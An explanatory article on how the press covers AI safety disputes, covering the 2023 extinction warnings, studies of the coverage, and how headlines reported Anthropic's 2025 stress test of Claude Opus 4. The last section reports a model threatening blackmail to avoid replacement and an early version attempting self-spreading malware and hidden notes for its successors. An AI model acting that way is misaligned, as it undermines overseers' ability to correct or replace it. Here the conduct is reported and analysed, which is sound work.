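# Press coverage of AI safety controversies: how reporting on threats and disputes inflames or informs

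## AI safety disputes and how news about them is made

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. The people who do it disagree with AI companies, governments and each other about how big the danger is and what to do about it. The gravest claim is that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, a possibility known as extinction risk. For years these disputes took place mostly on internet forums and in a few research groups. They became regular news after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Reporters have since covered them as business, politics and occasionally crime, for instance after the April 2026 firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home.

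### The parties

The companies that come up most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slower development of the most advanced models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea by that evening. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026), a story by the Associated Press (AP) news agency. On the financial side, another AP story, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock market listings that could break records, though OpenAI had just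 postponed its own.

Present and former employees are a distinct group in these disputes because they have seen things outsiders haven't. Seven senior people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Such insiders can be very good sources, but they may own shares in the company or resent it, and they often can't show a reporter the documents behind what they say.

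Safety researchers work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Many of the older ones come from a small social world that *A guide to the AI tribes*, by Justen, traces back to a 1990s mailing list. A prominent voice on the list was the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible and later became the best-known advocate of stopping it. The web forum LessWrong grew out of his writing. A second strand is tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and to its biggest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has put more than $530 million into the field since 2016. The two strands quarrel, especially over Anthropic. Some in the first see it as a company building the thing it warns about, while some in the second see it as a cautious competitor that might prevent disaster. Justen wrote his guide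 as a talk for new AI journalists, and he discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, gets money from Coefficient Giving, one of the groups he describes.

Groups that want a pause or a ban have lately been bypassing newsrooms to take their case to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one of them, ControlAI, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while a single video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. Opponents tend to call people in these groups and safety researchers "doomers", a mostly hostile label for anyone who thinks extinction risk is high.

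Critics concerned with present harms are easy to confuse with those who warn of extinction, since both groups want to restrain the companies. They worry about biased systems, surveillance, exploited data workers, and the energy and water that data centres use. Well-known figures include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker. Many of them regard extinction talk as part of the problem. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that the executives' warnings gave them a convenient way to avoid addressing existing harms, and she found it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. A story that sets "the industry" against "its critics" therefore merges at least two groups that disagree. It also leaves out sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton,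 who expect AI to transform society roughly as electricity did and reject both utopian and catastrophic predictions.

Officials' views on AI safety cross party lines. President Trump's White House has resisted a slowdown, arguing that the United States would lose its lead over China. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wants to force a pause. But in 2025 Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon both opposed a measure to punish states for regulating AI, and the Senate voted it down 99 to 1. Investors such as Marc Andreessen argue that delay would lead to preventable deaths and fewer breakthroughs, and that safety rules protect big companies from small rivals. Others have financial ties to several sides. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, provides most of Coefficient Giving's funds and was a major early investor in Anthropic.

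### Why the dispute is hard to report

In *Why I'm having trouble covering AI*, published in May 2023, Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, recalled how reporters went back over what social networks had done to society after the 2016 US election. Those reporters could study events that had already happened. The worst harm in the AI dispute hasn't happened, so reporters have no scene to visit or survivors to interview, and they can't check the forecasters' record on earlier events of the same kind.

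Reporters normally handle uncertainty by calling more people. Newton found that this didn't help much, because the people who had thought hardest about AI gave very different answers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had just left Google in part to warn about the technology. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer, thought the fears were misplaced. A story that quotes one researcher from each side looks fair but implies an even split, and Newton's impression was that more researchers sided with Hinton. Journalists have to decide how much space to give each view, and readers rarely learn how they do it.

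Reporters also have limited access to evidence about how AI models behave, because the companies hold much of it and decide what to publish. Amodei conceded in his essay that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) singled out that line as the important admission. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, which should help. Reporters often hear about worrying results from the companies whose models produced them. At a workshop for journalists described in FAR.AI's *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025), researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI presented their own work on models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The OpenAI speaker, Jason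 Wolfe, stressed that the bad behaviour had appeared in stress tests, under conditions unlike ordinary use, a sort of caveat that is easily lost in news coverage.

Strangely, company leaders themselves warn of disaster. Journalists usually give extra weight to an admission that hurts the speaker, and a chief executive who calls his own product dangerous seems to be making one. But the warning may also advertise how powerful the product is, or invite regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to bend the rules in its own favour. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) went further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real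 problems*, arguing that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it. Relying heavily on that argument is a problem because insiders are also the ones who have seen the unpublished results.

Sacks's dare is a test of sincerity, and Altman had given some evidence of his when he said that OpenAI would stay private for the year because it had too much safety work to do. But sincerity doesn't settle whether a warning is true, since an executive can profit from a true warning or sincerely believe a false one. It is more useful for a reporter to find out what evidence the executive offered and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

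Critics of the coverage complain about different things. Newton worried that he mentioned the danger too little. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of repeating the industry's "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, objected that the coverage gave readers too few answers.

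### From tip to correction

A story starts with a tip, a document, an event or, often now, a post. Amodei's essay went up on his own website, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis posted their endorsements on X. Every newsroom could see them at the same moment, which pressures reporters to publish before they have called anyone. Errors enter at this stage through forged or cropped screenshots and tipsters who know half of what happened. Posts also make coverage more heated, since people write them to rally their own side.

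An editor then decides whether it's a story. Conflict, famous names, novelty and likely clicks all count in its favour. *The case for journalism on AI*, an undated post by a Tarbell employee, argues that revenue from clicks discourages the in-depth reporting the subject needs. It also cites a colleague's estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time, and roughly 100 more part-time. That is one person's guess, and newsrooms were adding AI reporters, but if it's roughly right, most big AI stories fall to people who normally cover something else. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice because most of them are stories that nobody wrote.

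*AI Literacy & Communication*, from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, describes how reporters can end up adopting the views of sources with a financial interest in the outcome because they lack the technical knowledge to verify those sources' claims or ask hard questions. This can happen without anyone lying. CNTI recommends a wider range of sources, including affected workers, critics, and technical experts from outside the industry. When news of a crime breaks, the first sources are police, bystanders and whatever a suspect seems to have posted online, and early details often turn out wrong. A reporter who fills the gap by asking a partisan for a reaction will get an inflammatory quote about facts nobody has established.

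Headlines are written late, and at many outlets an editor writes them rather than the reporter. They have little space, so qualifications are the first thing cut. The Axios headline of 13 September, "AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes", is a fair example. Berkowitz used the same phrase in the article, but he also wrote of a slower pace of development and cautioned that the companies might not agree on what "slow" meant. ABC News reported that Altman said pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Someone who saw only the headline would miss these qualifications.

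Other outlets then pick the story up. Some republish it whole. Both AP articles above appeared on the ABC News website, so a mistake in AP's text would have appeared there too, and on the site of every other client that ran it. Others rewrite the story without contacting the original sources. The news that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares that year came from an interview with Fortune, and Axios then included it in its account of the day with a link to a post on X. No one has shown that this introduced an error, but each retelling is a chance to drop a condition or turn a "may" into a "will". Pickup also creates a false impression of confirmation, because ten outlets running the same agency copy are all relying on one source.

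Finally, the original outlet sometimes corrects the story by amending its page and adding a note. The rewrites, screenshots and videos made from the first version mostly stay unchanged, and many readers never return to the page. An editor can fix a wrong date or a misattributed quote, but newsrooms have no routine for correcting a story in which every sentence is true and the emphasis is misleading.

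### Frame, agenda-setting, amplification and contagion

Researchers who study the effects of news have terms for what happens along this route and after it.

A report's *frame* is the selection and emphasis that suggest what a problem is, who caused it and what should be done about it. On 16 September 2026, AP published a story about AI leaders' "rare agreement" on safety. About seventeen hours later, it published another about "divisions" in the industry over the same proposals, with the same reporter on both bylines. Both stories were defensible, but they emphasized different people. The later one gave Zuckerberg's objections their own section.

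*Agenda-setting* is the effect that the amount of coverage an issue gets has on how important people think it is. If two weeks of front pages about rogue AI led voters to rank AI above housing costs in importance, that would be agenda-setting, even if none of them changed their mind about how dangerous AI is.

*Amplification* is growth in the audience of a claim or act because others report, repeat or dispute it. Debunking a claim can therefore amplify it. When Bode told his subscribers that software was not about to kill everybody on the planet, he also passed the claim on to any of them who had not heard it.

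*Contagion* is an increase in the chance of a violent act because people learned of an earlier one. An example would be a man who attacks an executive's house after reading about a similar attack, and who would not have done so otherwise. That last condition is hard to establish, because two attacks in the same month may both come from the same grievance, without news of the first influencing the second attacker.

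### Accuracy, belief and behaviour

People arguing about bad coverage tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether a report is accurate, whether it changes what its audience believes, and whether it changes what anyone does.

Accuracy is the easiest to assess, but a reporter can describe a claim correctly without helping readers judge whether it is true. Berkowitz reported that Amodei thought rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. Readers can confirm that Amodei wrote this by checking his essay, but whether he is right is a separate question. Complaints about the press need the same checking. Bode wrote that news outlets had spent weeks telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness. Some may have, but the Axios article contains no such claim.

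Showing how a news report affected beliefs requires evidence from its audience as well as the text, ideally a comparison between people who saw the report and similar people who did not. Polls taken before and after a burst of coverage are weaker evidence, because the events themselves or a conversation at work may have changed people's opinions.

The effect of coverage on behaviour is even harder to establish. Most people who come to fear AI will do something ordinary about it, such as signing a petition, or will do nothing. Attacks are so rare that even a large survey would be unlikely to include a single future attacker. Showing that coverage caused an attack would require evidence that the attacker saw it, that it changed his mind, and that he would not have acted without it. A browsing history can help establish the first but is little help with the other two.

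Whether a news story is accurate is a separate question from whether it leads readers to act. An exaggerated story about a laboratory test might mislead a million readers without moving any of them to act. A fully accurate report on the attack on Altman's home could make a second attack more likely.

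## The extinction warnings of 2023 and what studies of the coverage found

Three texts brought extinction risk to a general audience in the spring of 2023: an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, an essay in Time magazine that dismissed the pause as far too little, and a one-sentence statement signed by leading scientists and executives. All three are short and public, so anyone can check what the coverage left out.

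### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, released in late March and signed by more than 1,100 people, called on AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, so the request affected only the few companies that could build something more powerful. On 31 March, after questions and discussion in the media, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it had not asked for a pause or ban on all AI research, or on the use of systems already on the market.

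News reports varied in how accurately they described the scope of the proposed pause. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* gave the limit correctly in its headline, as a pause on "AI models bigger than GPT-4". Fortune (2023) wrote of a moratorium on "advanced A.I. systems", which omits the threshold but keeps the gist, although the story's web address contains the words "6 month ban". Business Insider called it a moratorium on AI development and gave the threshold a paragraph later. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described a moratorium "in the study of AI", which, taken literally, would have stopped academic research too.

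Fortune also led with Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder. The institute's own list of prominent signatories began with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest in computer science. Putting Musk first is normal news judgement, since far more people have heard of him. But it also frames the story by inviting readers to judge the request by what they think of Musk.

### The essay in Time

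Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, appeared on 29 March. He expected that building an AI much smarter than people, under anything like present conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth, so he thought a six-month pause would achieve very little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, a falling cap on the computing power anyone could use, and tracking of all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Governments and militaries would not be exempt.

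The trouble came from his passage on enforcement, which presupposes an international agreement banning large training runs. It describes a country outside the agreement that, according to intelligence reports, is building a large GPU cluster. In that case, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

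DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, put the airstrike clause in its headline without the condition and said Yudkowsky thought "we" should be prepared to blow up rogue data centres, though he had meant governments. Futurism's headline, preserved in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers* (2023), left out the agreement, the country outside it and the word "rogue". It also presented a willingness to bomb in a particular case as a call to bomb now. The article quoted the condition accurately but introduced the proposal with the phrase "by any means necessary", which does not appear in the essay.

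Vice went furthest, reporting that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. Several paragraphs later, it quoted the passage in which he proposed something else. Business Insider's summary included his demand to "shut it all down" but didn't mention force. That was gentler on Yudkowsky, but someone who read only the summary wouldn't know that he was prepared to risk a war.

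Yudkowsky answered with two additions to the essay. On 30 March he distinguished lawful force, which backs every law and treaty, from unlawful force, which is what people usually mean by "violence". The next day he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He said he had meant that the allies should bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

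He was right about the nuclear strikes, but Vice's headline, about nuclear war being preferable to advanced AI, was closer to his essay than he acknowledged. He had written that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. The headline replaced "extinction" with "developing advanced AI", which are equivalent only to someone who accepts his forecast.

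Sympathetic readers had trouble with the passage too. In the comments under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post of excerpts on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person summarised the proposal so briefly that another added a clarification, and the first then edited the comment. Others argued about whether "treaty enforcement" was the right description for striking a country that had never signed the treaty. One commenter compared it to the convention against biological weapons, whose members might plausibly use force against a non-member that flouted it. Yudkowsky conceded that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, and offered Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

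The airstrike clause follows a semicolon and is a complete command, so an editor can quote it alone without changing a word, and need not be hostile to do so. The shortened version omits who would act and under what authority, so "calls for bombing" could describe an appeal to parliaments or to anyone with a grievance. Yudkowsky has repeatedly had to explain the difference, including in a later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which separates calling for a law from calling for "individual outbursts of violence".

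The forecast reached the White House within days. Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that according to one expert "literally everyone on earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and the room laughed. Much of the coverage was about the laughter. The Independent put it in the headline of *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023). Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* described the end of life "at the hands of self-aware machines", although Yudkowsky had written that the danger didn't depend on whether AIs were conscious. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* gave the fullest version of his claim, keeping both "most likely" and the reference to current circumstances.

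### One sentence in May

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk in May. Its signatories agreed that the world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was too short to need abridging. It gave no probability, date or mechanism and proposed no law, so a scientist who put the chance of extinction at one percent and another who put it at fifty percent could both sign it.

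This made the statement easy to quote accurately but hard to interpret. A reporter who wanted to tell readers how worried the signatories were, or what they wanted done, had to ask them. The word "risk" was also essential to the statement's meaning, and easy to lose. Time's cover the following month had the words "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I picked out. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a frequently cited survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 5 percent chance of leading to an outcome such as human extinction. That is high enough to justify the statement, but far less alarming than the cover or Yudkowsky's "most likely".

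### Panic or publicity

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies how people talk about technology, thinks the press spread a panic. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she wrote that the public was "flooded with doomsday scenarios" and given only a choice between utopia and apocalypse. She also objects that reporters seldom told readers about the movements and donors behind the warnings.

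Much of her evidence is about what people read. A New York Times journalist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot was among the paper's most-read stories ever, according to a Microsoft executive. A Guardian writer said that his piece on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Such readership explains why an editor might commission another frightening story, but it doesn't measure how many such stories ran. Popular stories are also the ones people remember when they describe the coverage.

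Weiss-Blatt's own account of the airstrike proposal has the fault she criticizes in others. She left out the proposal's conditions, listed it next to talk of violence against AI labs and developers, and presented both as suggestions from the same "dystopian" camp.

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, made almost the opposite complaint in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). He granted that there were plenty of killer-robot stories, but argued that news about AI mostly follows the industry and takes its claims at face value. Timnit Gebru, a critic of present-day AI harms, had similarly criticised news organisations for hyping the technology in every boom without checking what they wrote in the last one.

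Both complaints can apply to the same article, though they sound incompatible. When the head of an AI company warns of extinction and a newspaper prints the warning without asking for evidence, Weiss-Blatt can count the article as panic and Nielsen as deference to industry. Fortune's list of people who signed the pause letter included the chief executives of two AI companies.

### What the counts show

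To get beyond memorable examples, researchers use content analysis, coding many news items by fixed rules and counting what they contain.

Nielsen relied mainly on a 2018 study from his own institute, in which J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found that nearly 60% of UK news articles on AI were prompted by industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources in the coverage came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers similarly found that outlets in their country treated AI more as business than as science and quoted few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them.

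This supports Nielsen's view of the years before ChatGPT fairly well, but it supports his view of 2023 less well because, as he acknowledged, most of the research predates the boom in generative AI. Weiss-Blatt cites *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, a study of UK headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% of the headlines concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% could be about anything from extinction to cheating in exams, and headlines tend to be starker than the articles under them. According to Nielsen, the same study found that headlines alternated between promised solutions and imminent danger.

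Two studies from 2025 cover the period in dispute. They aren't independent, because the same team produced both using the same news database, GDELT. For the larger one, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched for 41 AI-related terms, kept only articles from national news outlets with a political bias rating, and managed to download 42,853. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out articles that described effects of AI and summarise the harmful effects. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported at least one harm.

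Existential risks, which included extinction, loss of control and AI acting against human interests, appeared in 7.24% of those articles. That is roughly 1,180 articles, or a little under 3% of everything the team downloaded. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination in 32.9%. An article could fall into several categories.

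The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, covered the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same months but used a different list of risks. The category that included extinction accounted for 20.0% of American articles that reported a harm and 21.4% of Israeli ones. These figures are consistent with the 7% because the category also includes ordinary failures, such as chatbots with weak safeguards. Within this category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about those failures, while right-leaning ones wrote more about mass harm and extinction. In the larger study, existential risk similarly appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones.

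| Study | Material and period | Coding | Main shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, via Nieman Lab | UK news articles, 2018 study | What prompted the article; who its sources were | Nearly 60% prompted by industry; 33% of sources from industry |
| UK headline study, via Freethink | UK headlines, early 2023 | Subject and tone of headline | 13% on positive uses |
| *Global Perspectives* | 16,312 articles reporting harms, 27 countries, January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against 1,060 human-coded harms | Societal 50.6%; legal and rights 32.9%; existential 7.24%; environmental 1.86% |
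| *Informing AI Risk Assessment* | 12,385 articles reporting harms, six countries, January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against 300 human-coded harms | Safety failures, including extinction: 20.0% (US), 21.4% (Israel) |

GPT-4o's coding was more reliable in the six-country study than in the 27-country study. In the first, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. In the second, the equivalent score was only 0.60, although two human coders had agreed almost perfectly. Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories in which the model caught at least 70% of the cases that the humans had found. Many of the model's apparent errors were defensible alternatives, but it put about 15% of the harms they checked in a plainly wrong category. The exact figure of 7.24% therefore deserves little weight, but the error would have to be enormous for existential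 risk to have rivalled jobs, deepfakes and privacy.

That is a problem for the strong version of Weiss-Blatt's complaint, that doomsday stories swamped everything else, but a narrower version could still hold. She is mainly describing a few months of 2023, and an average over almost three years would hide a spike in May and June. The counts also treat a magazine cover and a paragraph on an inside page as equal. Most of the articles the team wanted were missing or behind paywalls or sign-up pages, and two of her best examples come from the New York Times and the Financial Times, which both charge for access.

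Neither study recorded who the sources were, so neither can directly test Nielsen's complaint. Only 38% of the downloaded articles in the 27-country study, and 40% in the six-country one, reported any harm from AI. A story can be critical without reporting a harm, but these figures don't suggest a press obsessed with danger. The collection stops in October 2024, almost two years before an Anthropic researcher's resignation went viral in September 2026, and coverage may well have changed since.

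### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

A different objection to the 2023 warnings is that, even if they are sincere, they draw attention away from harms that are already happening. A Nature editorial made this case that year and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week after the editorial, the Washington Post quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, as Lennard did when executives called for a slowdown in 2026.

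This is partly a claim about how readers think, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three survey experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. None of the 10,800 people took part twice.

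Participants in three of the groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate problems, and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in how sensational they sounded.

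The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, the main question was how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed different things, so in the May experiment they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they used all three measures. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data.

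The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
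| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

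As expected, the extinction headlines made people take the risk of extinction more seriously, though the effect was modest, at about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not appear to distract people from present harms. Of the seven estimated effects on views of immediate risks, six were positive, and the only one that clearly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance was an increase. If anything, reading about one possible danger of AI seems to make people slightly more willing to believe in others.

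The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less. It only just misses the threshold and might be real, since deepfakes may look minor next to the end of the world. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce the drop, but it wasn't an exact repeat. Half of the May participants were British, while all of the June ones were American, and each person rated only one statement per category in May but all of them in June. Hoes and Gilardi describe the results on impact as mixed and conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Their title is less careful and states flatly that the narratives do not distract.

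In the June experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about the same. The university's press office led with these results, under the headline *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The headline is accurate enough for two of the three measures, but it leaves the distraction question, which the experiments were designed to answer, to the body of the press release.

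Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over months of coverage. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, had presumably already heard about extinction risk, which would make any effect of a few more headlines look smaller. The headlines also appeared without the context real ones usually have, such as a familiar outlet's name, a friend's angry comment or other stories alongside them.

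A more basic difficulty is that participants can rate every risk highly without choosing between them. Someone can score both extinction and biased algorithms at nine out of ten, but a legislator with one free afternoon has to choose which hearing to attend. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to a real choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, gives a roughly correct reading of the experiments. It takes them as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open whether extinction talk shifts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. On the other side, the review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance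 agendas can leave documented harms less visible.

The 27-country counts partly test whether the extinction warnings crowded present harms out of the news. Articles on societal risks outnumbered those on existential risk by seven to one, which doesn't look like crowding out. The critics have a better case on environmental harms, which got only about a quarter as many articles as existential risk. But the totals can't establish that one displaced the other, because editors might have ignored data centres' water use anyway. A better test would follow the same outlets week by week through the spring of 2023 to see whether stories about present harms became rarer as the warnings arrived.

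## The "blackmail" test of 2025 and how a laboratory result becomes a headline

Reporters covering the extinction warnings of 2023 could check what someone had predicted but not whether it would come true. In May 2025 they had a test result to report. Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. In one test, the model often threatened to expose an engineer's secret when another AI system was about to replace it. Within days, news sites were reporting that an AI would blackmail people who tried to switch it off.

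### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. Invented emails implied that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often responded by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

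The testers had found that the model strongly preferred milder tactics, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. They deliberately ruled those out, so the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

It chose blackmail in 84% of "rollouts" (separate runs of a scenario) when the emails described the new system as more capable but having the same values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system's values were different, though Anthropic didn't say how much higher.

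The 84% figure was therefore not the chance that Claude would blackmail a customer. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. The high rate is consistent with that description because testers can build a very unusual situation and run it as many times as they like.

The number was easy to quote without its conditions because the card gives the 84% in one paragraph and describes the two-option design in the next. In the blog post *System Card*, Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted the first paragraph but not the second. He did quote an earlier passage explaining that the model acted this way when ethical means weren't available, and he remarked, "Proper science fiction".

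### What the reports kept and lost

One of the first reports, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), mentioned the fictional emails and made clear that the finding came from Anthropic's own document. It also explained that the company had raised the model's risk rating largely because of nuclear and biological weapons, not blackmail. But it wrote only that the model had attempted blackmail on "multiple occasions". It left out the two-option design, which is a reason to be less worried, and the 84% figure, which is a reason to be more worried.

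Axios also quoted Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, as saying that an early version had tried to write self-spreading malware and leave hidden notes for its successors. The quotation ended just before Apollo added that these attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice". Axios also didn't mention that this early version had a severe tendency to obey harmful instructions, or that Apollo had told it to pursue some goal "at any cost" in most of the tests.

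HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) has an especially wide gap between article and headline. The article described the fictional company and quoted Anthropic's sentence about the two options. The headline omitted both but mentioned Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic.

Entrepreneur magazine's headline, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025), turned a rate from one invented office into a prediction about any reader who tries to shut the model down. The line below it was much better, since it gave the 84% figure and explained that the choice was between blackmail and deactivation. In The Decoder's headline, Claude "blackmailed an engineer", although the engineer didn't exist. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* described the invented employee as one of the people who had built the model.

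Two broadcasters ran almost the same headline on their websites. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reads like a description of the system's normal behavior, though the story's first sentence mentioned testing and credited Anthropic. The BBC edited the article about two weeks later but did not change the headline. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* said the model had the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", just below a line that called the affair "fabricated".

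Other outlets included some of the conditions. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* ended with "Says Anthropic". Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* continued "in 84 percent of self-preservation tests", so readers could tell roughly what the percentage measured. PC Gamer gave the same rate but kept the word "rollouts", which few of its readers would have known meant test runs.

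| Version | Mentions a test or fiction | Mentions limited options | Gives the 84% | Credits Anthropic with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Axios, article | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| HuffPost, article | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Axios, headline | No | No | No | No |
| HuffPost, headline | No | No | No | No |
| BBC, headline | No | No | No | No |
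| Shibu, headline | No | No | No | No |
| Shibu, line below headline | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| IBTimes UK, headline | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Notebookcheck, headline | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PC Gamer, headline | Only in jargon | No | Yes | Yes |

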